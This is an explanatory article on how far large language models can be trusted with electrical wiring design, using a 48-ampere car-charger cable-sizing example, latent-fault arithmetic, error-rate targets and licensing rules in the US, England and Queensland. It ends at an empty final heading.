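# Trusting large language models with electrical wiring and other safety-critical building work

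## How wiring faults cause harm and what language models are asked to do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in reply to written requests, some of which concern the wiring of buildings. A householder might ask which breaker suits a new oven, an electrician might ask for the rule on sockets near a bath, and a design office might upload a drawing for checking. A wrong answer to any of these can lead to a wiring fault inside a wall, which may start a fire or give someone a fatal shock years later.

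In an ordinary domestic circuit, current flows to the appliance through the line conductor ("live" in Britain, "hot" in North America) and returns through the neutral. The supply connects the neutral to earth, so the neutral stays close to zero volts, while the line conductor is at 230 volts in Britain and 120 volts for most American sockets. A third conductor, called the earth or ground, connects the exposed metal of appliances to earth and carries no current unless there is a fault.

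### Four faults

Undersized conductors, loose connections, missing earthing and reversed polarity are all dangerous, and none of them need stop the lights from coming on.

An undersized conductor overheats. A current of I amperes through a resistance of R ohms produces I²R watts of heat, so the heat rises with the square of the current. A conductor's ampacity is the current it can carry continuously, in given conditions, without exceeding its temperature rating. A cable buried in loft insulation or bundled with others sheds heat slowly, so it has a lower ampacity than the same cable in open air. If a cable with an ampacity of 20 amperes carries 30, it produces 2.25 times the heat it can safely lose. Its insulation softens or turns brittle, and may eventually fail or ignite nearby material. A fuse or circuit breaker prevents this by cutting the supply when the current stays above the device's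 rating, but only if someone chose that rating to suit the cable. For example, a 32-ampere breaker would let the 20-ampere cable carry 30 amperes indefinitely.

Loose connections are harder to guard against. A loose terminal screw leaves a small, poor contact with added resistance. At 0.1 ohm and 20 amperes, the contact gives off 40 watts, about the power of a soldering iron, in a space the size of a fingertip. The heat oxidises the metal, which raises the resistance further. If the contact opens and closes, the current can jump the gap as an arc hot enough to ignite dust, timber or plastic. An ordinary breaker does not trip, because the current is no more than the appliance normally draws. Arc-fault devices detect the electrical pattern of an arc and catch some of these faults, but many installations don't have them.

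The danger of missing earthing is electric shock. Suppose the line conductor inside a washing machine wears through its insulation and touches the metal case. If the case has a sound earth connection, a large current flows and the breaker normally trips in a fraction of a second. Without that connection, there is no visible sign of the fault, and the machine may keep running with its case at 230 volts. If someone with a body resistance of 1,000 to 2,000 ohms then touches the case and a tap at the same time, between a tenth and a quarter of an ampere flows through them. That current can stop the heart but is far too small to trip a 16-ampere breaker.

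The residual-current device (RCD), called a ground-fault circuit interrupter or GFCI in the US, is designed for this case. It compares the current going out with the current coming back and disconnects the power when they differ, typically by 30 milliamperes in a British home and about 5 in an American one. When current leaks to ground, the power goes off within milliseconds, according to *Easily Installed Device Protects Family Against Electrocution*, a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The person may still feel the shock. If someone touches line and neutral at once, the device does not trip, because the outgoing and returning currents remain equal. A plain RCD also does not detect overloads or overheated terminals.

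Reversed polarity means that an installer has swapped line and neutral. Lamps and kettles still work, but a switch downstream of the swap now interrupts the neutral instead of the line. The lampholder therefore stays live when the switch is off, and a person changing the bulb would reasonably think it is dead. A fuse that ends up in the neutral can also blow and leave the appliance at full voltage. The swap itself does not trip a breaker or an RCD.

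### What the fire and electrocution figures count

Official statistics give a rough idea of the scale, though "electrical" covers much more than fixed wiring. The U.S. Fire Administration, a federal agency, publishes yearly figures in *Residential Building Electrical Malfunction Fire Trends*. Its definition of an electrical fire includes appliance defects and misuse as well as incorrectly installed wiring. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), the private body that writes the American wiring code, sorts fires by the equipment involved. PropertyCasualty360's *The 10 deadliest building fires in US history* (2026) gives an NFPA average for "electrical distribution or lighting equipment", a category that NFPA's *Home Structure Fires* defines to include cords, plugs and lamps as well as installed wiring and outlets. The federal and NFPA figures overlap, so adding them would count many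 fires twice.

British categories have the same problem. The *Core Data Set* from the charity Electrical Safety First counts every accidental home fire in England with an electrical source, and attributes 46.5% of them to misuse and 15.2% to a faulty supply. *Electrical wiring fires increase across UK*, from the IET, the engineers' professional body, gives a narrower figure for distribution fires, which it describes as those in fixed parts such as wiring and fuse boards. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service logs "wiring, cabling, plugs" as a single source of ignition, so some of those fires probably began at a plug.

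Secondary sources confuse the categories further. *5 Common Causes of Electrical House Fires*, a web page by the training firm Elec Training, puts the 25.9% share for appliances and their leads under a heading about faulty wiring. It also gives Electrical Safety First's UK total as the total for England. Language models learn from pages like this one as well as from the original sources.

*Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) is the fullest American source on electrocutions. It links about 100 deaths a year to consumer products, but excludes deaths at work and most deaths from direct contact with installed wiring, which are the most relevant to wiring safety. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports work deaths in *Fatal occupational injuries by event or exposure*. Overhead power lines account for 30% of all US electrical deaths and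 48% of those at work, according to ESFI (2025), an American electrical-safety foundation. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has published death-certificate counts for England and Wales up to 2020.

| Place and period | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 23,700 fires, 305 deaths | Home fires from electrical malfunction, appliances included | U.S. Fire Administration |
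| US, 2019–2023 | Over 31,000 fires a year | Home fires involving distribution or lighting equipment, cords and lamps included | PropertyCasualty360 |
| England, about 2018–19 | 14,186 fires | Accidental home fires with any electrical source, misuse included | Electrical Safety First |
| UK, 2021 | 3,953 fires | Home fires in electrical distribution | IET |
| US, 2018–2020 | About 300 deaths a year | All electrocutions, power lines included | Hanway and colleagues |
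| US, 2024 | 130 deaths | Workers killed by exposure to electricity | BLS |
| England and Wales, 2013–2020 | 13 to 23 deaths a year | All deaths from electric current, power lines included | ONS |

Cooking starts far more home fires than wiring does. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)* reports 167,800 home cooking fires in the US in 2023. In England, cooking appliances started 42% of the 23,795 accidental home fires in the year to March 2026, according to the government release *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (MHCLG, 2026). In English buildings other than homes, though, electrical distribution is the largest specified source of ignition, at 17%.

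US fire data give a crude upper limit for wiring alone. Campbell (2022), in *Home Fires Caused by Electrical Distribution and Lighting Equipment*, put the NFPA category at 32,620 fires and 430 deaths a year for 2015–2019. Wiring made up two-thirds of those fires, or more than 21,000 American home fires a year, according to *Home fires caused by electrical equipment* (2023), a summary of the same NFPA data by the trade body pinfa. The categories do not record how many began with a bad design or a bad instruction. Age and abuse must explain a good share. When distribution fires rose in South Wales, the Welsh Government could not establish why in *Electrical fires in Wales* (2019), but thought it reasonable to suspect old or damaged wiring, wrongly rated or improvised fuses, and overloaded sockets.

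### Wiring rules

Wiring rules are the technical code that an electrical installation must meet. They specify things like the smallest conductor for a given load, where a circuit needs an RCD, and how to earth it. The US has the National Electrical Code (NEC), the UK has BS 7671, and Australia and New Zealand share AS/NZS 3000. These codes cover different supply systems, and an answer that is right under one may be dangerous under another. For example, black insulation marks a hot conductor in an American house, but the neutral in a British house wired before the colours changed in the mid-2000s.

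Wiring rules can differ within a country, even between neighbouring states. The NEC first appeared in 1897, and NFPA now revises it every three years. It is a model code, as IEEE's *National electric code* explains, and has legal force only where a state, county or city adopts it. Many places adopt it with local amendments, and some stay on an older edition.

The differences affect everyday questions. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC® Changes*, prepared for the state's adoption review, lists new ground-fault protection requirements for permanently wired vehicle chargers. For outdoor outlets on single-phase circuits up to 150 volts to ground, the 2026 edition raises the threshold for GFCI protection from 50 to 60 amperes. Section numbers also change, so one that was correct in 2023 may now refer to a different subject. The rules for ordinary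 wall switches moved from Article 404 to Article 406, and a larger reorganisation will follow in 2029.

A job under any of these codes normally has four steps. A designer works out the loads and picks cables and protective devices, and an installer runs the cables and makes the connections. Someone then tests the work with instruments, before and after switching on, and someone inspects it against the code. On a small domestic job, one electrician may do nearly all of this. In the US, a local authority also issues the permit and sends its own inspector. Several people can therefore have a chance to catch a design mistake before anyone relies on the circuit, provided that more than one person is involved and they do not all depend on the same wrong answer.

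### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training on a very large amount of text adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts the next token well. Further training makes it more likely to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. To reply, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Current models usually write out a long stretch of working first, which removes many errors. But the same procedure produces both correct cable sizes and merely plausible ones, and the model states both with the same confidence. The training text mixes countries, code editions and bad forum advice, and the model can still give a definite number when the question omits the length of the cable run. Retrieval and tool use help. With retrieval,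 software searches a collection of documents, such as the adopted code, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. With tool use, the model passes part of the task to another program, such as a cable calculator, and uses the result in its reply. Retrieval can still fetch the wrong edition, and a calculator will size the cable for the wrong load if the model misread it.

### The ladder of tasks

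Requests to a model differ enormously in what a mistake can do. In rough order of consequence, they run as follows.

1. Finding a clause. The user asks where the code deals with a subject and then reads the code. A wrong pointer mostly wastes time, unless the user takes the model's paraphrase and never opens the book.
2. Advising a householder. Typical questions are how to replace a socket or why a breaker keeps tripping. An answer that recommends a bigger breaker turns a sound cable into an undersized one.
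3. Sizing a circuit. The model chooses the cable and protective device from the load, length, temperature and method of installation. If it skips one correction, say for cables bundled together, the result looks just as neat.
4. Checking a drawing or photograph. Here the harm lies in what the model fails to mention, since the user may read silence as approval. A photograph also cannot show how tight a terminal is, or whether an earth conductor is continuous behind the plaster.
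5. Interpreting test results. The answer helps to decide whether to switch on. A false "pass" can cancel the one step that would have exposed an earlier mistake.
6. Directing the person or robot who does the work. Each output becomes an action within seconds, perhaps with a hand already near a conductor, and nobody has time to review it.

The order is a judgement, and the second position is the most debatable. An engineer has the training to doubt a wrong cable size, but a householder usually does not, may skip the permit, and may be the only person who ever looks at the work. Amateurs were dying from following online instructions before language models were common. In *DIY electrical projects can kill you*, Ontario's electrical regulator, the Electrical Safety Authority, blames web videos and articles for encouraging people to build high-voltage devices at home, including rigs that burn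 branching patterns into wood. It puts worldwide deaths from wood burning at 30 or more, which looks far too low, since Hanway and colleagues found 65 in American records alone between 2016 and 2020. Among the named products in their ten-year count, only household appliances accounted for more deaths.

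## Tracing a wrong answer to harm and setting a tolerable error rate

Nobody can say whether a language model is accurate enough to size circuits without knowing which circuits, under which code, and who will look at the answer before the cable goes into the wall. The permitted task puts this in writing: what the model may do, for whom, under which code edition and with which inputs. For a firm that installs car chargers, it might read:

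One of the firm's electricians uses the model to propose the copper conductor size and breaker rating for one permanently wired car charger, on its own 240-volt circuit, in a house. The proposal must follow the 2023 NEC without local amendments. The electrician enters the charger's current setting, the wiring method, the temperature marking on the terminals at both ends, the highest air temperature along the route, any thermal insulation around the cable, and the number of loaded cables bundled with it. If any of these is missing, the model requests it instead of giving a size. A second electrician checks every design before installation.

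The code line needs to give the edition and any local amendments, not just "the NEC". New York City (2025) still bases its electrical code on the 2020 edition, with the city's own amendments. Using a newer edition can raise or lower the calculated load. LightNOW's *Top Lighting & EV Charger Changes In The 2026 NEC* (2025) reports that the 2026 edition lowers the general load a designer must allow for in a house from 3 to 2 volt-amperes per square foot. That takes 2,000 volt-amperes off a 2,000-square-foot house, so a model that used the new figure in a city on the old code would understate the load on the supply. But the same edition counts a car charger at its full rating, without the discount that most other household loads get.

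Who the user is also matters. The 2026 edition of the code allows only a qualified person to install a permanently wired charger, so a tool that guides a householder through the job would help them break the code wherever that edition applies.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) rates each use of a model by its autonomy, from "assisted" to "fully automated", and by the impact of a wrong output. The charger task is "guided", because the model proposes a design and a person must approve it, and a wrong output would have a high impact. Dropping the second electrician and sending designs straight to the installer moves the task into a higher risk class, even with the same model and the same error rate. The rating is weak where practice differs from the written procedure, because an electrician who approves every design within two seconds still counts as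 a human in charge.

### A 48-ampere car charger

The most powerful chargers commonly found in American houses draw 48 amperes, often for hours at a time. The NEC treats such a load as continuous, so the circuit needs a margin. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *Understanding 2023 NEC Requirements for Solar PV and Energy Storage Systems*, a training text, section 625.41 requires the breaker's rating to be at least 125% of the charger's. Since 48 × 1.25 = 60, the charger needs a 60-ampere breaker. The text applies the same 125% to the conductor, which therefore needs an ampacity of at least 60 amperes.

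The next step is to look up the conductor in Table 310.16. *NEC Proposed TIA No. 1691 Final CMP Ballot Results* (Caldwell, 2023) reprints the 2023 table for a proposed amendment that affected only much smaller conductors. Sizes are in American wire gauge (AWG), where a lower number means a thicker wire.

| Copper conductor | 60 °C column | 75 °C column | 90 °C column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 AWG | 40 A | 50 A | 55 A |
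| 6 AWG | 55 A | 65 A | 75 A |
| 4 AWG | 70 A | 85 A | 95 A |

The applicable column depends on the wiring method and the terminals. If the installer pulls separate wires through conduit and the terminals at both ends are marked 75 °C, the designer may use the 75 °C column, where 6 AWG is rated for 65 amperes, which is enough. NM-B, the plastic-sheathed cable in most American houses, has wires with 90 °C insulation, but section 334.80 limits it to the 60 °C column, where 6 AWG is rated for only 55 amperes. The next size in the table, 4 AWG, is rated for 70 amperes, which is enough.

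For a 48-amp charger, "use 6 AWG" is right for conduit but wrong for NM-B cable, and the question "what size wire for a 48-amp charger?" omits the wiring method. In a similar example from Mike Holt Enterprises, a 40-amp charger needs 8 AWG in conduit but 6 AWG as NM cable.

An inspector cannot spot the mistake from the cable and breaker alone. EC&M, an American electrical trade magazine, gives the example of a heater that draws 43 amperes. With the 125% margin it needs 53.75 amperes, so 6 AWG NM cable on a 60-ampere breaker is correct. The code lets a designer round up to the next standard breaker size, so a 60-ampere breaker may protect this 55-ampere cable. The same cable and breaker are wrong for the charger, which draws only 5 amperes more than the heater. On many chargers an electrician can also adjust the current, so a circuit that was correct at 40 amperes becomes wrong when a later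 owner turns it up to 48. The 2026 edition requires a permanent marking of the full-load current on the outside of the charger, which LightNOW explains as a way to check the circuit size.

### How dangerous the thinner cable is

Electricians and officials disagree about this case. In a public comment on the 2026 code, included in NFPA's panel papers, Wayne Whitney argued that the ban on 6 AWG NM cable has no basis in physics. The cable can carry 55 amperes continuously, and the charger draws 48. The cable fails a separate rule about terminals, which depend on the attached wire to draw heat away. The product standard tests a 60-ampere breaker with 4 AWG wire if its terminals are rated 60 °C, and with 6 AWG if they are rated 75 °C. A breaker with the higher rating has therefore passed its heat test with 6 AWG wire. The panel rejected the change, citing the section that already governs terminal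 temperatures, but did not dispute his account of the heat.

In the New Jersey Department of Community Affairs' *Construction Code Communicator* (2023), the state's code assistance unit reads the 2020 edition as allowing 6 AWG NM cable for chargers up to 48 amperes. It reasons that the 125% margin exists to protect devices from heat, which the cable's 60 °C limit already does. The unit acknowledges that a significant share of code officials differ on the question.

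A rough calculation partly supports Whitney. Table 310.16 is based on surroundings at 30 °C, so 6 AWG NM-B warms by about 30 °C when it carries its full 55 amperes. Because heating is proportional to the square of the current, 48 amperes would warm it by about 23 °C. The wire would reach 53 °C in a cool wall and 78 °C in a 55 °C attic, both below its insulation's 90 °C limit. But a breaker may carry 110% of its rating continuously, or 66 amperes here, according to a 1981 report from NIST, the US measurement institute. If someone later connected a load that large, the wire in the same attic would reach about 98 °C.

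A model could easily choose 8 AWG NM-B by forgetting the 125% factor and reading the 75 °C column, which lists 8 AWG at 50 amperes. As NM-B, it is rated for 40. At 48 amperes, it carries 20% more than its ampacity and gives off 44% more heat than it would at 40. In a hot attic, charging the car is enough to bring it to the same 98 °C.

Thermal insulation and bundling can use up the margin too, though test results differ on how much. NIST's report notes that house wiring buried in thermal insulation can exceed the code's 60 °C limit. The Copper Development Association, an industry body, passed a bundle of NM-B cables through one sealed hole in hot weather, ran it at 80% of the cables' design load, and measured up to 112 °C. In a 1985 University of Toronto study cited by EC&M, cables in spray foam stayed below 54 °C. The bundling and the weather probably explain most of the difference. Both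 experiments used cable thinner than 6 AWG, so neither settles the charger question.

A firm could defend putting 6 AWG NM-B in either class. It is safer to count it as a dangerous error unless the local authority accepts it, because the designer cannot know what the next owner will connect and the breaker will not stop a 60-ampere load. The firm should write down its decision before testing the model, because people will otherwise be tempted to reclassify awkward cases once they have seen the score.

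### From the answer to the wall

Other wrong answers about the same charger fail in other ways, and different checks catch them.

| The model's answer | Who or what could catch it | Result if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 AWG in conduit, where 6 AWG would do | A cost-conscious reviewer | Wasted copper |
| Right size, wrong section number | Anyone who opens the code | Wasted time |
| 6 AWG NM-B on a 60 A breaker | A reviewer who asks for both load and wiring method | Probably nothing at 48 A; overheating if the load or the surroundings get worse |
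| 8 AWG NM-B on a 50 A breaker | The same reviewer | Cable above its ampacity whenever the car charges |
| No earth conductor | The installer, or an earth continuity test | Shock from a metal case after a second fault |
| An ordinary 50 A socket for a plug-in charger | An inspector who reads the marking on the socket | Contacts that overheat under hours of load |

*Improperly Installed EV Charger Causes Overheating and Damage in Residential Garage* (2024), a report by British Columbia's regulator, Technical Safety BC, describes a homeowner who smelled burning rubber while a Tesla was charging. The socket had arced and burnt beyond repair, and investigators found that an electrical contractor had installed it incorrectly. The 2026 NEC requires 30-, 50- and 60-ampere sockets for car charging to be listed for that use, because standard ones have failed from heat. A model trained on older material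 may well recommend a standard one.

Oversized cable is the usual example of an error that costs money without endangering anyone. It should be counted separately, because a tool that always picks the next size up would make no dangerous cable errors but could still be useless to a contractor who has to win bids. However, a wire too thick for the charger's terminals may tempt the installer to trim strands to make it fit, which creates the hot, loose contact that the thicker wire was supposed to avoid. Oversizing a breaker is also unsafe, because a higher rating reduces protection.

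An unnecessary refusal is also a costly error, at least for an electrician, who will look up the answer. A householder may guess instead and get it wrong.

### Counting latent faults

A latent fault is a dangerous defect that remains in a finished installation after every check. The expected number is a simple product:

**latent faults = jobs × dangerous-error rate × share missed by the reviewer × share missed by tests**

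Suppose that a model produces 100,000 circuit designs and makes a dangerous error in 1% of them, or 1,000 designs. Suppose also that every error is an undersized cable and that the electrical tests catch none of them. If reviewers miss 10% of the errors, 100 latent faults remain. If they miss 40%, 400 remain, and with no reviewer, all 1,000 remain. All these inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

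The assumption about tests is less extreme than it looks. A continuity test shows that a conductor is unbroken, and an insulation test shows that current does not leak between conductors. Sound 6 AWG cable passes both tests even if the circuit needs 4 AWG. The defect appears only as heat after a long period under load, when the electrician has left.

The last factor should be measured on the errors that remain after review. If reviewers catch the obvious errors, the rest may be harder than average for the tests to catch, and a share measured on a random mix of errors would be too optimistic an estimate. It's also better to run the formula separately for each type of error and add the results. Suppose half of the same 1,000 errors are undersized cables, which the tests always miss, and half are missing earths, of which the tests miss 5%. Reviewers who miss 10% of each type let through 50 of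 each, and the tests then leave all 50 undersized cables and two or three missing earths. A better reviewer or a better model would reduce that total, but better instruments would hardly change it.

The formula can also be solved for the highest error rate a firm can tolerate. Suppose a firm will accept 10 latent faults in 100,000 designs, its reviewers miss 10% of dangerous errors, and its tests catch none of the rest. It then needs a model that makes dangerous errors in at most 0.1% of designs. If its reviewers miss 40%, the limit drops to 0.025%, or one design in 4,000. A firm needs thousands of test cases to show a rate that low with any confidence.

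The formula does not cover fires and injuries. Extending it to them would require knowing the chance that a given fault hurts someone over the life of the building, which must differ enormously between 6 AWG NM-B in a cool basement and a charger with no earth. That chance cannot be worked out from the official fire figures.

### How often people get it wrong

If electricians made dangerous errors in 5% of designs, a model that made them in 1% would be an improvement. The available figures don't allow this comparison, because they measure defects in finished work, whatever their cause, rather than errors per design.

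Some of the most useful figures come from Australia, where the Clean Energy Regulator inspects a sample of subsidised solar and battery systems. Random checks on 7,000 rooftop solar systems in 2013 found 19% substandard, and inspectors shut down 4% on the spot as unsafe (pv magazine, *Nearly 20% of Australia’s PV home systems substandard, watchdog finds*, 2013). Inspectors report physical findings from a checklist (Clean Energy Regulator, *Inspections update no 24*), so such figures show what is wrong with a system but not whether the designer or the installer caused it.

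UTS's *More than 60 percent of home battery installations inspected in Australia* (2026) reports that inspectors rated 60.8% of 1,278 home battery systems substandard between July 2025 and April 2026, but only 1.2% unsafe. Much of the difference may be faults in paperwork and labelling, since the Clean Energy Regulator names labelling as a common problem. The sample may also lean towards bad installers. The regulator's *Solar battery inspection results report* explains that the regulator picks installations at random but also does extra inspections of work by installers it has found to be non-compliant.

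Bureau Veritas' *EV charging point survey* found that more than 20% of 325 British charge points were dangerous or potentially dangerous. Bureau Veritas sells such inspections, and "potentially dangerous" is a broad category.

Unsafe work therefore runs from about 1% to more than 20%, depending on the equipment, the sample and the inspector's definition. These defects survived design, installation and whatever checks took place, so they should be compared with latent faults, not with the model's raw error rate. In the first illustration above, latent faults came to 0.1% of designs. That is far below the Australian figure of 1.2%, but it covers only one kind of design mistake. The Australian figure also includes loose terminals and all other installation mistakes, which installers would still make when following a perfect design.

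Inspections are imperfect, though there is little evidence of how imperfect. Minnesota's labour department told the NFPA panel that its staff complete over 170,000 electrical inspections a year. It listed about 90 staff, which comes to roughly eight inspections per person per working day. An inspector on that schedule can check what is visible, but will not often recalculate the load on a circuit. New York City's code addresses this problem by providing that a satisfactory inspection does not amount to approval of a violation.

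### Choosing the target

A firm could justify almost any model under the target "no worse than a competent electrician", because the baseline is anywhere between 1% and 20% and the firm could pick a convenient survey. Most people would propose this target first, and it is easy to explain to a client or a court. On the charger question, competent people do not even agree on the right answer. A firm could get a better baseline by giving its own electricians the same designs as the model, under normal time pressure, and marking both sets of answers blind. That takes some working days, but it measures the comparison the firm cares about.

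A fixed tolerable risk avoids the baseline problem. The firm decides how many latent faults it will accept and works back to an error rate. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar method for automatic control systems. Engineers start from the rate of dangerous failures allowed for the whole system, which depends on its safety integrity level, and assign part of it to the AI. A wiring firm that accepts 20 latent faults per 100,000 jobs from all causes might likewise reserve half for workmanship and leave 10 for the model's designs. Braband and Schäbe also warn against simply counting errors and would weight them by importance. On that principle, a missing earth should count far more against the limit than 6 AWG NM-B in a cool wall. Someone still has to choose both the 20 and the weights, since neither follows from any calculation.

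British safety law uses a third standard, under which an employer must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For the charger tool, a form that requires the user to state the wiring method would take a programmer a few hours to build and could remove most errors of the 6 AWG kind. The firm should add it even if the model already meets its numerical target. Whether to add a second reviewer is harder to decide. At an assumed $5 a design, reviewing 100,000 designs costs $500,000. If that reviewer caught 90 of the 100 remaining faults, removing each would cost about $5,600, which is cheap for a fault that would have burnt down a house but expensive for one that would have done nothing for forty years. Whitney makes the same kind of argument in his complaint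 about 4 AWG cable. He expects hundreds of thousands of new 48-ampere chargers, many of them on NM cable that will need the thicker copper, and he sees no safety benefit from the change.

Requiring a firm to reduce errors as far as practicable works poorly alone, because it sets no error rate at which the firm must stop using the tool. The firm should therefore also have a fixed ceiling for each type of dangerous error, and should still take every inexpensive precaution when errors are below it. Comparison with electricians is then most useful for checking the ceiling. If the firm's own staff could not come close to meeting it, either the ceiling is unrealistic or the firm had a problem before it adopted the model.

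### What people would do without the model

The case for a looser target is strongest for householders, because many of them will do the work whatever anyone recommends. In Ontario, a safety campaign by the Electrical Safety Authority found more than 400 cases of charger work done without a permit, according to Auto Service World. Some of those installers were probably tradespeople avoiding a fee, but no inspector was due to check any of the work. If householders would otherwise rely on a guess or a forum post from another country, a model that is sometimes wrong may still prevent injuries that would happen if a strict target kept it off the market.

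Suppose that 10,000 householders would wire something unaided, and that 10% of them would make a dangerous error. If a model cuts that to 2%, it prevents 800 dangerous faults. But a helpful tool also attracts people who would otherwise have hired an electrician. If electricians leave a dangerous fault in 0.5% of such jobs, every 1,000 people who switch to doing the work themselves with the model add 15 faults. About 53,000 people would have to switch to cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, and the most important one, the 10%, is also the hardest to measure because work done without permits isn't recorded. The argument doesn't apply to a design office that replaces its engineer with a model, because the alternative there was the engineer's work, not unaided DIY.

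One shared model can repeat the same mistake across many buildings. An electrician who misreads the NM-B rule gets it wrong only on their own jobs, perhaps a few dozen a year, and the electrician in the next town probably gets it right. If 48-ampere chargers on NM-B make up 1% of 100,000 designs, and the model always wrongly answers "6 AWG", it repeats one fault 1,000 times and can still score 99% overall. Otten and colleagues relate the usual engineering concept of exposure to this scale of use, across users and processes. They also note that small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's output substantially. A shared error may therefore appear only with some phrasings, which makes it harder to find.

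Once someone notices an error that the model repeats, the firm can correct it for every future user and, if it kept the designs, list the houses that need a visit. Nobody can do that for the habits of several thousand separate electricians. Until someone notices, though, the average error rate completely hides the error, so the target needs a limit for each common type of job as well as for the total.

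## Who may do, approve and answer for electrical work

A language model cannot hold an electrician's licence, apply for a permit or sign a test certificate. Its output has no legal standing until a person adopts it by installing the cable or signing the design. That person is responsible for it much as if they had worked it out alone. This is true in the United States, England and Queensland, but they differ in who that person may be and who checks the work.

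| | United States | England | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the wiring | Licensed electricians and, in many places, owners in their own homes | Anyone, if the result is safe | Licence holders, with narrow exceptions |
| Who approves it | The local inspector | A registered electrician, for their own work, or building control | The licensed contractor, who tests and certifies it |
| Rules in early December 2026 | Whichever NEC edition the state or city has adopted | BS 7671:2018 with Amendment 4 | AS/NZS 3000:2018 as amended, plus the state's own regulation |

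### American permits and code editions

Under the NEC, the local "authority having jurisdiction" interprets the code. This is usually the office that issues the permit and sends the inspector, and its interpretation applies on site even if an engineer or a model gives good reasons for a different one. On larger buildings a licensed engineer usually has to seal the drawings, and state boards allow this only if the engineer had real control over the design. An engineer who sealed a model's drawings without reading them would break that rule even if the drawings had no errors.

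Electrical Contractor's *Risky Business* says that once a place has adopted the code, "anything less is illegal". But the adopted edition varies by state. At the start of December, Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC® Adoption List* had nine states on the 2026 edition, with Washington due to join them on the 31st. Another 18 were on the 2023 edition and 14 on the 2020 edition. Tennessee still used the 2017 edition, and six states set no edition for most buildings. The edition can also vary within a state. Indiana applies the 2008 edition to commercial buildings and the 2017 edition to one- and two-family houses, and New York City keeps the 2020 edition although the state has moved to 2023.

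The same answer can therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in the next. The 2026 edition's lower general load for houses took effect in Texas on 1 September, but Oklahoma uses the 2023 edition, so designers there must still use the higher figure.

Electrical rules vary by date as well as by place. *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code* (Morris, 2026) reports that the state moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition in September, which added a requirement for whole-home surge protection. A design without it could meet the state's code in August and violate it a month later, though inspectors generally go by the date of the permit application. In New Jersey, the code assistance unit read the 2020 edition as allowing 6 AWG NM cable for a 48-ampere charger. The state moved to the 2023 edition in August 2026, and a model that retrieves the old newsletter cannot determine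 from it whether that reading still applies.

A model may also rely on manufacturers' manuals. EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code* explains that under the new edition, a manufacturer's instructions may be stricter than the code but never less strict. An answer that matches the manual can therefore still violate the code.

### England's self-certifying electricians

England has no electrician's licence, so a householder may legally rewire a house. Part P of the Building Regulations requires anyone who designs or installs home wiring to make reasonable provision against fire and injury. Some jobs are also notifiable, including a new circuit, a replacement fuse box, or a change to wiring close to a bath or shower. An electrician in a competent-person scheme, such as those run by NICEIC and NAPIT, can certify their own work, and the scheme notifies the council. Anyone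 else must notify building control before starting or appoint a registered certifier.

BS 7671 is a standard rather than a law, but BSI's *Requirements for Electrical Installations. IET Wiring Regulations* (2026) calls it the most widely accepted way to demonstrate compliance with the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989. Amendment 4 came out on 15 April 2026, and the previous version lapsed on 15 October, according to BSI's *BS 7671:2018+A4:2026*. According to a supplier's guide, Auvi's *BS 7671 Update* (2026), the design date determines which version applies, so a job designed in September and installed in December may still follow the older one.

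The amendment adds a chapter on stationary batteries and a section on Power over Ethernet, and largely rewrites the section on medical locations, according to Electrical Safety First's *IET & BSI publish Amendment 4 (2026) to BS 7671:2018* (2026). Installer Online's *NAPIT welcomes IET and BSI’s statement on Amendment 4 (2026)* says it also covers alterations and periodic inspections. A model's answer about a home battery could therefore omit the new chapter's requirements. Following that answer would not automatically be an offence, because a designer may show that another method is just as safe. But the electrician must declare on the installation certificate that the work complies with BS 7671, and state which amendment. If the electrician followed the outdated answer and named Amendment 4, the declaration would be false.

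Regulations that followed the Building Safety Act 2022, in force since October 2023, place stricter duties on designers. A business that designs building work must be competent and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that work built to its design would comply. These duties apply to other buildings as well as high-rise blocks. A firm probably could not meet them if its staff relied on a language model for electrical knowledge they lacked. The Act also gives people 15 years to sue over new work that leaves a home unfit to live in, which is long enough for some hidden wiring faults to become apparent.

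### Queensland's licence rule

The Electrical Safety Act (Queensland Government, 2002) defines electrical work to include installing, testing, replacing and repairing electrical equipment. Changing a fuse or a light bulb is exempt, as is other work that someone without electrical expertise can do safely. Only an individual can hold an electrical work licence. The maximum fine for working without one is 400 penalty units, and the state revises the dollar value of a unit.

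Design does not appear in that definition, so a model that proposes a cable size is not doing electrical work. A firm that uses a model to design an installation must still ensure that the design is electrically safe. It cannot transfer that duty to anyone else or contract out of responsibility for something it could have controlled. Breaching the duty is an offence even if nobody gets hurt. The maximum penalty for a company is 5,000 penalty units, or 15,000 if the breach exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury.

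The Queensland Government's *Electrical Safety Regulation 2026* (2026), in force since 1 September, requires licensed workers to follow the wiring rules and contractors to give the customer a certificate that the tested work is electrically safe. It refers to the wiring rules, AS/NZS 3000, as amended or remade, so a new edition can become law in Queensland without changing the regulation. Intertek Inform, which sells standards, lists the 2018 edition as current, with a ruling added in 2024. When that edition appeared, the Electrical Safety Office's *Wiring Rules 2018* (2018) gave electricians six months to switch and kept the old rules for some projects already under way.

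A new edition of a companion standard can also change cable sizes. In Western Australia, the 2025 edition of the cable-selection standard, AS/NZS 3008.1.1, became compulsory on 19 June 2026, according to WA Building and Energy's *Updated electrical installation standards for battery systems and cable selection*. The old tables may well give the same size for a particular job, but a designer has to check.

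A local rule can also block a design that meets the national standard. Suppose a Queensland householder wants an extra light, and the sockets in the house have no safety switch (the Australian name for an RCD). A model working only from AS/NZS 3000 could design the lighting circuit correctly, but under section 30 of the state regulation the electrician must not install it unless the job includes fitting the missing safety switch or an exception applies, such as an emergency.

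### The Bunnings extension lead

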